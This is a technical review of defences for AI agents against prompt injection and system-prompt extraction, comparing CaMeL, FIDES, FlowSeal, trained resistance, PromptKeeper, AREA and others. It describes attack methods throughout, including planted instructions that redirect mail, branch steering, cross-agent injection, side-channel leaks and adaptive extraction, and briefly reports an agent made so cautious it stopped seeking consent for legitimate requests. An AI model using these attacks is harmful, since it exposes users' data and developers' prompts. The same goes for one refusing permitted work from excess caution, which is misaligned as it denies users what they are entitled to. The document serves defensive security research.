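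A stricter approach is to forbid everything that no rule permits. This might well have prevented the PixelLeak uploads, even if nobody had thought to write a rule about screenshots. But it can also block most of an agent's legitimate work. In one test of *LEANGUARD*, agents could read data but not change it. The success rate of planted instructions fell from 22.3% to 3.8%, and the completion rate of legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. Completion stayed at 75% only in telecoms, where the legitimate tasks rarely required changes. Forbidding by default therefore suits agents with narrow jobs, or operators willing to write permissions for each task.

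More specific rules reduce false alarms with less loss of detection. Kekatos and colleagues replaced "no payment without approval" with "no payment to an account that has not appeared in the customer's earlier transactions". In the banking runs, the share of harmless runs that triggered false alarms fell from 44% to 24%, while the detection rate fell from 79.2% to 70.0%.

This rule depends on the agent's record, and an attacker can write to that record. When the researchers added one line that looked like a genuine account entry, the rule accepted the attacker's account in 94% of the runs it had previously flagged. They then changed the rule to trust only values returned by a lookup the agent itself had made, which stopped the trick completely without reducing detection. The two versions had performed identically on the original recordings, so only a test with an attacker could show that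 the first was unsafe. Data-flow rules such as CaMeL's apply this distinction between sources throughout the system.

Some attacks do harm through the text of the agent's reply, without any forbidden action. In the customer-service and travel tests of *LEANGUARD*, these attacks succeeded 30.2% of the time with the guard and 41.0% without it. A checker for tool calls has nothing to compare such a reply with. To stop these attacks, an operator needs a monitor that reads text, and such monitors make errors.

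## CaMeL: keeping instructions apart from untrusted data

Google DeepMind researchers and colleagues published the CaMeL design in 2025. They assumed that a model may follow planted instructions it reads, so CaMeL keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the agent's actions. It also records where every value came from, which none of Copilot's failed filters did.

### One request, two models

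The division of labour comes from Simon Willison's *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), which proposed splitting an assistant into a privileged model, which takes the user's request and can call tools, and a quarantined model, which reads untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software passes data between the two under variable names. The privileged model can have a summary displayed to the user, but the summary never enters its context. Willison called the proposal "pretty bad" because it makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use.

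*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025), which introduced CaMeL, describes a gap in the design where a privileged model chooses the actions and a quarantined model reads untrusted data. In the paper's example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. Text planted in the notes can't change which actions the privileged model chooses, but it can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The assistant then sends the document to the attacker.

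CaMeL handles the request as follows.

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but no notes, mail or files. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python. Simplified, the program is:

```
notes   = open_notes("last meeting")
name    = quarantined("document Bob wants", notes)
address = quarantined("Bob's address", notes, type=Email)
doc     = fetch_file(name)
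send_mail(to=address, attach=doc)
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It stores the notes in a variable that the privileged model never reads.
3. The quarantined model reads the notes and returns a name and an address. It cannot call tools, and the second answer must have the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and its permitted readers. The paper calls these tags capabilities.
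5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that examines the tool, the arguments and their tags and then allows or denies the call.

This is a form of information-flow control. If the program computes a value z from x and y, z inherits the restrictions of both:

sources(z) = sources(x) ∪ sources(y)

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Suppose the user and Bob may read the notes, and the user, Bob and Carol may read the requested file. The program used the notes to choose the file, so only the user and Bob may read the result. A policy for sending mail could allow the call if every recipient may read the result, and otherwise require the user's approval. The outcome then depends on what the attacker writes in the notes.

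| Planted in the notes | Result |
|---|---|
| An order to delete the user's files | No deletion, because the program contains none |
| An outsider's address in place of Bob's | The interpreter stops the mail and asks the user |
| The name of a salary file that Bob may not read | The interpreter stops the mail and asks the user |
| The name of an old contract that Bob may read | Bob receives the wrong document |

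The design also helps protect privacy. Extracting an address is easier than writing a program, so a small model on the user's own computer could do the quarantined work. Willison (2025) points out in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that the company running the privileged model would then never receive the notes.

### What the guarantee covers

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls CaMeL's main guarantee control-flow integrity, which means that the agent's tool calls stay within a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, such as the tool descriptions. Untrusted data may determine which branch of the plan runs, but it cannot add a new one. The policies provide a second guarantee, about which values may reach which tools, that is only as good as the policies. Each policy applies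 to a single call when the agent makes it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) notes, so rules on the order of tool calls need additional mechanisms.

Neither guarantee ensures that the values are correct, as the old contract shows. Planted text can also distort a summary that the user reads and acts on. CaMeL treats the user's entire request as trusted, so if a user pastes a stranger's text into it, that text carries the same authority as the user's own instructions.

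The choice of branch becomes a serious weakness when an agent operates a computer through its screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to such agents. The privileged model cannot see the screen, so it has to plan in advance for every notice and error that might appear. Its plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five calls and four branches for tasks with ordinary tools. The quarantined model's description of the screen determines which branch runs. A deceptive web page can manipulate that description, an attack the researchers call branch steering. They checked the description against the page's code and against a second model, but some attacks got past both checks. Policies help little here because the effect of a click depends on what is on the screen at that point.

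### Leaks that the tags miss

Information can also escape from CaMeL without any tagged value leaving the system. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes two such side channels.

One leak comes from code that does not run. Suppose a program sets a public flag to "rich" and changes it to "poor" only if a secret account balance is low. When the program changes the flag, CaMeL tags it as secret. If the balance is high, the flag is left unchanged and stays public, so a later step may send it out. The recipient then knows that the balance is high. An attacker who can write only to the notes cannot insert such code, so the leak can occur only if the plan happens to contain it.

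The second comes from the software that restarts a program after a failure, because this software lies outside the interpreter and carries no tags. Whether a policy blocked a run can depend on a secret, so each restart can reveal one yes-or-no fact about it. Twenty such facts can pick out one value among about a million. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025), who work for a start-up in the field, also name timing, error messages and the number of times a loop runs as sources of leaks, but they offer no measurements.

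Better programming languages can close some of these channels. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes its programs in Scala, and the compiler tracks which files and connections each piece of code can use. Code that processes secret data must not have any outside effects. The compiler checks every branch before the program runs, including branches that the program will not take.

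Garby and colleagues built a small language and proved that it satisfies noninterference, which means that changing the protected inputs cannot change the probabilities of what an observer sees, except by affecting whether the program finishes. A proof checker has verified the theorem. Their agent resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs on banking tasks. CaMeL has no comparable proof, and its designers name formal verification as important further work.

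### What CaMeL costs on AgentDojo

AgentDojo, the usual test for such defences, simulates an office, a Slack workspace, a bank and a travel service. It has 97 user tasks and 35 attacker goals. Pairing each task with every goal from the same setting gives 949 attack cases. Software checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it did what the attacker wanted.

In the June 2025 version of their paper, Debenedetti and colleagues report that an agent with CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% without it. The first version gave 67% for the agent with CaMeL, a figure that Tallam and Miller still cite.

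Other researchers have measured larger losses. In *SecureClaw* (2026), the developers of a rival system reran CaMeL and found that none of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 tasks (30%). They had to adapt CaMeL's code to their test setup, which may have put it at a disadvantage. Garby and colleagues report that switching on CaMeL's policies halves the share of banking tasks it completes.

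Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without its policies to measure the effect of separation alone. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks from another benchmark, AssetOpsBench, CaMeL lowered completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average loss was 13.4 points. The loss should continue to shrink as models improve and write better plans, but on this evidence it is still considerable.

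Most failures occurred because the privileged model has to write the whole program before the tools return any data. An ordinary agent can add a step when a search result shows that one is needed, but CaMeL can only follow branches already in the program. The model also needs the format of every tool's output in advance, so the researchers had to add it to the tool descriptions. In some runs, a tool returned data for a different period from the one requested, and the program continued without detecting the mismatch.

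CaMeL also takes more computation. With GPT-4o, it used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an unprotected agent on the median task, according to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025).

The loss is greatest for agents that work through the screen. Foerster and colleagues report keeping up to 57% of the performance of a frontier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They tested the protected agent on 109 tasks that the unprotected agent had solved, and counted a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. On a single attempt, the protected agent solved 31 tasks, or 28%.

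### Agents that pass instructions to other agents

Many systems now have a coordinating agent that assigns tasks to specialised agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues, who include one of CaMeL's designers, found that protecting each agent separately does not protect the whole system. In the example with Bob, the coordinator might insert the address from the notes into "Send the contract to …" and pass the full sentence to a mail agent. The mail agent treats the whole sentence as its user's request, so its privileged model reads text that an attacker may have written.

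The researchers demonstrated this with three agents running GPT-5.2, each protected by CaMeL. Text planted in a database of job applicants caused the last agent to add an email that sent the applicants' data to an outsider. Their fix gives each request two fields, one for instructions and one for data. The interpreter keeps anything that came from a tool out of the instruction field.

They also split AgentDojo's tools among several agents and ran all 949 attack cases on five models. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0% with the additional rule. Every attack that succeeded against the separately protected agents crossed from one agent to another in this way.

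### FIDES plans one step at a time

Microsoft's FIDES (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*) combines the same kind of labels with a more flexible planner. It gives each value, and the conversation as a whole, an integrity label (trusted or untrusted) and a confidentiality label (who may read it). In an ordinary agent, one untrusted email would make everything after it untrusted. FIDES puts such an email in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name, so the conversation stays trusted. The planner still sees results that would not lower the conversation's trust level, and can use them to choose its next step.

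Ordinary software checks each call before it runs. One policy allows an important action only if trusted information led to it. Another allows data to be sent only to people who are permitted to read it. For an email, the operator can require a trusted recipient but accept an untrusted body. FIDES would then reject Bob's address if it came from the notes but could accept it from the company directory. After a refusal, the planner receives an error message and can try another approach.

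Some tasks require the planner to learn something from untrusted text, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. FIDES can limit a quarantined model's answer to yes or no. An attacker can still falsify the answer, but one bit is too little to carry a new instruction, so a policy may accept the answer.

In AgentDojo, 152 attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent running GPT-4o. Hiding untrusted data without enforcing the policies reduced this to 21. Some attacks still succeeded because the planner could open the variables. With the policies enforced, three attacks met AgentDojo's criteria for success, but the researchers reclassified them as harmless after reading them. This is a good result, but the test favoured the defence because the researchers had labelled as untrusted exactly the fields used in AgentDojo's attacks. A real operator does not know in advance where an attack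 will arrive.

| Tasks completed without attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, policies on | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, policies on | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The paper emphasises that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent under the same policies. However, average completion falls from 84% with the unprotected agent to 50% with FIDES. The stronger model, o1, did better, and both models are now old.

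FIDES is not guaranteed to stop every leak either. It tracks data that the agent copies into a call, but not what an observer could infer from the agent's choice of calls. Its developers considered a stricter rule impractical, because it would forbid almost any public action after the agent had read something secret. Planning step by step also uses more tokens. In Foerster and colleagues' tests on computer use, the token overhead was 29.6-fold for FIDES and 1.88-fold for CaMeL, because FIDES sends the planner the full history at every step.

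### Leaks without planted instructions

An outsider may also ask an agent for somebody else's private data. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) tested defences against this. One of the strongest was a system prompt that told the model to verify the requester's identity and obtain the owner's consent before sharing anything. With this prompt, the agent leaked 1.9 to 3.0% of the private items under known attacks, but 43.8 to 75.6% when the researchers disguised the request as ordinary shared work. The model did not treat the disguised request as a request for information, so it never began the checks.

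The paper's own defence, FlowSeal, uses software outside the conversation to decide whether the agent may share data. Each private record carries a label with its owner, and the software tracks which records the agent has read. When the agent tries to write or send something, the software checks the destination. It always allows trusted recipients and always blocks those on a blocklist. For anyone else, a separate language model compares the draft with the private records and returns only "safe" or "blocked". With FlowSeal, the agent leaked 0.5 to 2.3% of the items under the same three disguised attacks.

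The paper proves that no protected record reaches an unauthorised recipient unless that separate model makes a mistake. This guarantee is weaker than CaMeL's because the final check is a language model. The proof does not cover prompt injection.

FlowSeal completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, none of which required private data, close to the 75.9% of the best prompt-based defence. But when the owner was willing to consent, it completed only 32.7% of legitimate requests for private records, while the other defences completed 61.0% to 85.6%. The agent had become so cautious that it often failed to ask the owner for consent.

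| | CaMeL | FIDES | FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Sources and readers of each value | Trust level and readers of each value and of the conversation | Owner of each private record |
| Enforcement | Interpreter runs a program written in advance | Software checks each step that the planner proposes | Software checks outgoing calls, with a language model for doubtful cases |
| Attacks or leaks | 0 of 629 attacks succeeded | None after manual review | 0 to 3.3% of private items leaked |
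| Tasks completed | 77%, against 84% unprotected | 50%, against 84% unprotected | 72.4%, against 75.9% with the best prompt-based defence |

The last two rows come from different tests and models, so they can't be used to rank the three systems. Shim and colleagues did not test FIDES. They dismiss it because, they say, a language model enforces its policies, but Costa and colleagues describe a policy engine made of ordinary software. A better objection is that FIDES does not claim to stop leaks through what an agent chooses to do, rather than what it writes, and one of the three disguised attacks worked that way.

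### Training models to ignore planted instructions

The main alternative is to train the model itself to resist planted instructions. Developers give it examples that contain such instructions and reward it for carrying out the user's request anyway. The resulting agent needs no policies or documented output formats, and it can change its plan when it learns something new. It can also resist text that tries to distort a summary, which CaMeL does not defend against, and it can look at a screen, where separation has the greatest drawbacks.

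The progress has been rapid. Peters-Gill and colleagues' results for unprotected agents show how far apart recent and older models are.

| Model | Harmless tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded | Attacks that succeeded with CaMeL in each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
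| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.5 stopped every attack without CaMeL and completed more tasks than any other model. For an operator who expects only attacks like these, CaMeL would add cost but no measurable protection. According to Shim and colleagues, OpenAI also reports that its later GPT-5.6 Sol has a sixth as many injection failures as a production model from four months earlier. That is encouraging, but the ratio doesn't show the remaining failure rate or how many attempts an attacker had.

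A model can have a low attack success rate because it is too weak to carry out many of the attackers' tasks. This probably explains Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's result, since it failed most of the users' tasks too. Zero successes in 949 cases is also compatible with a true rate of up to 0.4%. The main limitation is that the attacks came from a fixed list. Adaptive attackers have defeated many published filters, and *AutoDojo* cites research in which attackers with full knowledge of the defence pushed success rates back above 90%.

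*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest test with human attackers, a public competition covering agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer. The 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Every model failed at least sometimes, with success rates per attempt ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models have since had successors, so the competition is better evidence that some attacks still succeed after training than of how often they succeed today.

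### Is half a percent acceptable?

Willison's answer is no, for the same reason as with filters that catch 95% of attacks: in application security, "99% is a failing grade". Shim and colleagues are less concerned, and leave prompt injection out of FlowSeal's scope partly because recent models have had success in containing it and because operators can buy filters for the attacks that still get through.

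At a success rate of 0.5% per attempt, an attacker would need about 139 independent tries for an even chance of at least one success. At 8.5%, the attacker would need only eight. The attacker could also email 10,000 users of the same assistant once each, which would produce about 50 successes at the 0.5% rate. Failures of a shared model also tend to cluster, so wording that works on one user's assistant may work on many others until the vendor retrains the model.

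However, companies already give employees access to confidential data, although some of them will fall for a fraudulent email, and limit what one deceived person can do. By the same reasoning, a 0.5% rate is tolerable for an agent that can at worst create a false calendar entry. Willison has the better argument when an agent reads mail from strangers and can send any file to any address, because the rate is not tolerable there.

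Separation also leaves some risk, because the user has to decide the difficult cases. In the example with Bob, a changed address triggers a request for the user's approval. If tired users approved one such request in ten, a tenth of the attacks that reached this point would succeed, which is far worse than 0.5%. Separation and trained resistance work better together. If the quarantined model fell for 0.5% of the attacks and users approved a tenth of the resulting requests, one attack in 2,000 would succeed, assuming the two kinds of failure were independent. Trained resistance also reduces the number of requests that attacks cause.

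CaMeL's designers acknowledge that repeated approval questions can cause fatigue and that somebody has to write and update the policies. Tallam and Miller suggest allowing read-only actions after a basic check, asking for a quick confirmation before changes to the user's own files, and reserving strict approval for payments, outgoing mail and other actions that are hard to undo. They have not tested how many questions this would avoid. The interpreter tracks where every value came from, so it could at least make each question more informative, for example by showing the user that Bob's address comes from notes that a guest had edited.

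Some requests let the untrusted data determine what the agent should do, which leaves CaMeL little to separate. Costa and colleagues classify about a fifth of AgentDojo's tasks as requiring the planner to act on what it finds in the data, and in banking and Slack the share is over 40%. The extreme case is "Do whatever this email asks". CaMeL has to refuse such a request or plan for every action the email might ask for. *AutoDojo* found that attacks succeed much more often when the user leaves the choice of action to the content, and it describes vague requests as typical of how people use agents.

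One defence against prompt injection is to limit what an agent can do. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a paper by 11 researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere, whose designs prevent an agent from taking on arbitrary tasks. An agent that only matches invoices to orders can work from a fixed plan and loses little usefulness. A general assistant loses much more, because people buy it to handle requests that nobody planned for.

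## Hidden prompts in 1,200 applications and how to protect them

CaMeL and FIDES protect an agent's user from outsiders, so neither design helps against prompt extraction, in which the user attacks the developer. Many applications are little more than a general model and a system prompt that defines its task, so a competitor who obtains the prompt can copy much of the product. The prompt may also contain passwords, or rules that help an attacker plan further attacks. OWASP, a foundation that publishes security advice for software developers, includes *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* in its list of the ten main risks for LLM applications.

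### Leaks on six platforms

*Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (Yang, Zeng et al., June 2026) reports the largest test so far. The researchers chose 200 applications on each of six platforms: OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe, ByteDance's Coze, and the agent platforms of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. They collected public extraction queries and sent each one to every application ten times. In total, 1,064 of the 1,200 applications leaked their prompts, and the share on each platform ranged from 81.0% to 93.5%. An application counted as leaking if any one query worked on it, so most queries may have failed.

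The researchers could not see the true prompts, so they needed another way to recognise a leak. If a developer had left contact details, they asked the developer to confirm that the text was genuine. If not, they counted it as a leak only if the query produced text with the same meaning in at least seven of its ten runs and two researchers independently agreed that it was a leak.

Consistency is reasonable evidence, though a model can also invent the same plausible prompt several times. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, tested the idea on prompts they knew. They trained a classifier to compare the answers to many different queries, and its high-confidence judgments that a prompt was genuine were correct more than 90% of the time on most models. Agreement between different queries is stronger evidence than agreement between repeats of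 one query, so some of the 1,064 cases may be inventions. The seven-in-ten rule also excludes applications that leak only occasionally, even though an attacker needs only one success.

| What the leaked prompt contained | Share of leaking applications | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Task logic and operating rules | 100% | 1,064 |
| Workflow details, such as tool names and parameters | 5.1% | 54 |
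| Private documents from the application's knowledge base | 4.7% | 50 |
| The developer's personal details, such as a home address | 2.9% | 31 |
| Access secrets, such as API keys | 1.6% | 17 |
| Internal rules against jailbreaks and prompt injection | 0.8% | 9 |

The prompts contain few access secrets, but these do the most immediate damage. The developer of a popular travel planner had put the key for a mapping service into the prompt, so anyone who extracted the prompt could use the service at the developer's expense. The developer cancelled the key after hearing from the researchers. They contacted 368 developers directly, and many of those who replied were surprised that users could extract the prompt. All six platforms acknowledged the reports, and Alibaba and Baidu rated the problem as a medium-severity vulnerability, but no platform had told the researchers of a fix.

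### Telling the model to keep the prompt secret

About 52% of the leaking applications had an instruction in the prompt not to reveal it. This figure alone is not enough to tell whether the instruction reduces leaks. Measuring its effect requires the leak rates with and without the instruction, which depend on how many of the 136 applications that did not leak also had it. The table gives both rates for four possible values of that number.

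| Share of non-leaking applications with the instruction (assumed) | Leak rate with the instruction | Leak rate without it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95% | 82% |
| 52% | 89% | 89% |
| 90% | 82% | 97% |
| 100% | 80% | 100% |

The same 52% is therefore compatible with an instruction that helps, does nothing or does harm. The researchers could not check how many non-leaking applications had the instruction, because those prompts stayed hidden. The last row does, however, limit how much the instruction could have helped. Even if every non-leaking application had it, about 80% of the applications with the instruction would still have leaked, which is far too many for a developer to rely on it.

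A controlled test, which compares the same prompts with and without the instruction, gives better evidence of its effect. *PromptKeeper* (Jiang, Jin and He, 2024) found in such a test that the instruction worked in only 18% of cases under hostile queries. *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2025) found such instructions effective, but tested them only against its own handwritten attacks. The instruction probably stops some simple attempts but fails against a wider range of attacks.

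### LeakBench and the cost of protection

Yang and colleagues built LeakBench to compare defences. It contains 50 realistic system prompts, 200 extraction queries for each model tested, and about 5,000 ordinary queries. Some extraction queries come from public collections, and others from software that automatically searches for effective wording. A judge model, GPT-4.1, scores how much of the prompt an answer reveals, from 1 (least) to 10 (most). It uses the same scale to score how useful the answers to ordinary queries are.

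| Defence | Leakage: Llama-2 7B | Leakage: Llama-3.1 8B | Leakage: Mistral 7B | Usefulness: Llama-2 7B | Usefulness: Llama-3.1 8B | Usefulness: Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy instruction | 4.73 | 6.14 | 5.76 | 7.29 | 7.64 | 6.64 |
| Four other kinds of added text | 5.37–6.08 | 5.63–7.09 | 5.25–6.39 | 7.11–7.63 | 7.13–7.59 | 6.00–7.09 |
| PromptKeeper | 2.58 | 5.85 | 2.53 | 3.99 | 5.57 | 4.45 |
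| PromptObfuscation | 1.14 | 1.12 | – | 4.34 | 5.34 | – |
| SysVec | 1.08 | 1.11 | 1.95 | 3.98 | 4.36 | 4.13 |
| AREA | 1.57 | 1.40 | 2.06 | 6.53 | 7.13 | 6.27 |

The four other kinds of added text are rare words scattered around the prompt, a long meaningless passage in front of it, a decoy prompt for the attacker to find, and a limit on how much the model may quote. Like the secrecy instruction, they keep the application useful but leave the prompt exposed. The main results include no score for an unprotected prompt, so the defences can be ranked against each other, but not compared with having no defence.

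Yang and colleagues also tested DataSentinel, a prompt injection detector, on the extraction queries, and it recognised only 38.3% of them. DataSentinel checks for attempts to take over the model's task, and a request to see earlier text need not contain one.

### Checking the answer before the user gets it

An output filter can block answers that contain the prompt, without changing the prompt itself. Zhang and colleagues tested a filter that withheld any answer sharing five consecutive words with the prompt. It stopped every verbatim leak from the three models they checked. But when they had the models change the form of their answers, Llama-2 70B still revealed most of the text of 68% to 80% of the prompts. The much weaker Alpaca-7B revealed almost none, because it could not carry out the change. A word filter therefore becomes less effective as models become more capable.

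PromptKeeper replaces word matching with a statistical test. It uses the probability that the model gave each token of its own answer:

M = (1/n) · Σᵢ ln P(rᵢ | p, q, r₁ … rᵢ₋₁)

Here p is the system prompt, q is the user's query, and r₁ to rₙ are the tokens of the answer. Copying makes the next token easy to predict. If the model gives every token a probability of 95%, M is −0.05, and at 40% it is −0.92.

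Before the application goes live, the developer generates answers to ordinary queries with the system prompt and without it. Each set gives a curve showing how common each value of M is. PromptKeeper then compares the two curves at the value for the new answer:

Λ = g_with(M) / g_without(M)

It accepts the answer only if Λ is low, meaning the answer looks like one the model could have written without the prompt. Jiang and colleagues normally set the limit on Λ so that the test would wrongly accept 5% of leaking answers.

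When an answer fails the test, PromptKeeper generates a new one using a dummy prompt of the same length and language, filled with general instructions. It does this rather than refuse because refusals can also leak information. Suppose a prompt limits an email assistant to 100 words. If the filter blocks every statement close to the true limit and lets the others through, an attacker can find the limit by trying different numbers. In a small demonstration of PromptKeeper's method, the service responded the same way to right and wrong guesses.

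Jiang and colleagues tested PromptKeeper on 79 real prompts from the GPT Store. They mainly measured how similar in meaning the attacker's guess was to the prompt, on a scale up to 100. With Llama-3.1 8B, the score was 91.0 without a defence and 73.1 with PromptKeeper. It was 73.2 when the model had never received the prompt, so by this measure PromptKeeper let the attacker learn almost nothing specific to the prompt.

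LeakBench gives a much worse result for the same model, a leakage score of 5.85, which is no better than some kinds of added text. Jiang and colleagues used 16 hostile queries and LeakBench uses 200, including automatically optimised ones, which may explain part of the difference. But Nayan and colleagues also tested PromptKeeper against two adaptive attacks, and the full prompt appeared in at most 3% of the reconstructions. That measure misses paraphrases, which LeakBench counts. PromptKeeper therefore seems good at preventing verbatim copies, but its protection against paraphrase is uncertain.

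The loss of usefulness in LeakBench is easier to explain. Yang and colleagues point out that answers to open-ended questions vary widely in probability, which produces false alarms. The test's design may add to these, because its examples of leaking answers are ordinary answers written with the prompt. A good answer that follows the prompt closely can then be mistaken for a leak and replaced with one from a model that has never seen the developer's instructions.

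PromptKeeper also needs the model's token probabilities, which providers of closed models often withhold. It would have to calculate new curves for every query if part of the system prompt changes each time, for example because it includes retrieved documents.

### Replacing the words with learned vectors

Inside the model, each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers. PromptObfuscation searches for a set of vectors to replace the readable prompt. These vectors make the model answer as it would with the original prompt but do not correspond to any readable text. *You Can't Steal Nothing* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced SysVec, which inserts its learned vectors into the model's middle layers instead of its input.

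These two methods have the lowest leakage scores in LeakBench because the context no longer contains a text to copy. They also make the application much less useful. Training compares answers on only a limited set of example queries, so the substitute may lose a rule that none of them involves. When Yang and colleagues built three agents on a newer model, PromptObfuscation preserved a simple persona well, but it damaged an agent with many detailed rules and made another unreliable at looking up documents.

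*ProxyPrompt* (2026) also replaces the original prompt with a substitute. According to Papernotes' *ProxyPrompt*, the substitute should keep the application working while making whatever an attacker extracts of little use for rebuilding it. The method achieved this in 250 of 264 test configurations (94.70%). This criterion is closer to a developer's concern than textual similarity is. Yang and colleagues concede that their leakage scores do not show whether a stolen prompt would help anyone clone the application. LeakBench doesn't include ProxyPrompt, so the 94.70% cannot be compared with the scores in the table.

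Learning the vectors takes time for every prompt. On one H200 graphics processor, PromptObfuscation took 31 to 39 minutes and SysVec 12 to 30, compared with about nine for AREA, which keeps the original text. Yang and colleagues support this difference with a theorem on how many numbers a substitute needs:

k · d ≥ ln |S| / ln(2R/η)

The substitute consists of k vectors with d numbers each, S is the set of possible prompts, R limits the size of each number, and η is the smallest difference that matters. The theorem is less informative than it appears. For prompts of 500 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000, with 1,000 distinguishable values per number, the minimum is about 850 numbers, and a single vector in Llama-3.1 8B already has 4,096. The theorem does not explain the measured times, which are convincing without it.

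### Attention drift and AREA

AREA is designed to make the secrecy instruction work rather than to hide the prompt. It builds on an explanation of why models ignore that instruction, which involves attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. The model gives every earlier token a score and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, using the same exponential formula that weights positions when Anthropic's probe is trained.

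Yang and colleagues measured how the model divided its attention between the secrecy instruction and the attacker's query:

DAR = A_instruction / (A_instruction + A_query)

Each A is the average attention weight on the tokens of that passage. The researchers tested 200,000 combinations of prompt, instruction and query on each of three models. In successful attacks the ratio tended to be lower, often from the first token of the answer. They call this shift of attention towards the query "attention drift".

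They attribute it to the exponential in the formula, which turns small differences in score into larger differences in weight. Most tokens have negative scores and hardly count. Of those that remain, slightly more belong to the attacker's query, and their scores are slightly higher. For passages of equal length, the paper's approximation is

attention on query / attention on instruction ≈ (ρ_query / ρ_instruction) · exp(μ_query − μ_instruction)

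where ρ is the share of tokens with a score of zero or more and μ is the average score of those tokens. Putting in the paper's figures for Llama-3.1 8B gives 1.08 · exp(0.096), or about 1.19. The query would then get 54% of the attention and the instruction 46%. For Mistral the split would be 62% to 38%. This is a modest advantage, while in the paper's example of a successful attack the instruction gets almost no attention. A few tokens with very high scores could account for the difference, but the averages don't show that they do.

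Low attention might also be a sign that the model is about to comply, and not the reason it complies. AREA provides a partial test of this, because it changes the attention directly. It places eight learned vectors after the secrecy instruction and before the user's query, and leaves the model and the prompt's text unchanged. The instruction contains a fixed refusal phrase. Training adjusts the vectors to reduce a combined loss:

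L = Lₜ + 0.5 · L_b + Lᵤ

- **Attention (Lₜ).** This is −ln(A_instruction / A_query) for the first token of the answer, apart from a tiny constant. It is 1.39 if the query gets four times as much attention as the instruction, 0 if they get the same, and negative if the instruction gets more.
- **Refusal (L_b).** This is high when the model gives the refusal phrase a low probability in response to an extraction query.
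- **Usefulness (Lᵤ).** This measures how far the model's word probabilities on ordinary queries differ from those without the defence. It is zero if they are identical.

Training required only 200 ordinary queries and 20 extraction queries. Leaving out the attention term made leakage worse, which supports the explanation, but leaving out the refusal term made it worse still. Much of the protection therefore comes from training the model to refuse.

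On LeakBench, AREA leaks slightly more than SysVec but keeps the application far more useful, which makes it the better choice for most developers. However, the average leakage score can hide serious failures. A score of 1.40 could mean that nearly every attempt revealed a little, or that 4.4% revealed the whole prompt and the rest revealed nothing.

Yang and colleagues also tested attackers who adapt. Queries designed against AREA scored between 1.00 and 1.34 on Llama-3.1, compared with 6.09 to 7.54 without a defence. A stronger attacker used another model to revise its queries over 100 rounds, based only on the answers it received. The researchers then picked out the most revealing answers by comparing them with the true prompt. Their similarity in meaning to the prompt reached about 0.67, where 1 is identical, mostly through paraphrase.

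They call this an upper bound because a real attacker does not have the true prompt for comparison. But the attacker had already obtained those answers and only needed to recognise the best ones. Zhang and colleagues' classifier did something similar by looking for agreement between answers, so a real attack may come closer to the bound than it might seem. Giving usefulness less weight in training restored some of the protection.

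AREA needs access to the model's input vectors, so only the company that runs the model can install it, not a developer who uses a closed model through an API.

### Linking the queries of a session

AdvGuard, which Nayan and colleagues presented in October 2026, examines only the user's messages. It needs no access to the model, its answers or the system prompt, so a developer could use it with a rented model. Its premise is that someone trying to extract a prompt over many turns keeps rewording similar questions, even if each one looks harmless.

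1. A small language model scores each new query by itself. If the score exceeds 0.8, AdvGuard blocks the query.
2. Otherwise, AdvGuard converts the query into a vector and finds the most similar earlier query in the session. If the two are similar enough, it links them. The threshold comes from a collection of 10,000 harmless queries.
3. The links join related queries into groups. AdvGuard adds up the similarities in each group, and once a group has 30 queries, a statistical test checks whether its total is unusually high.
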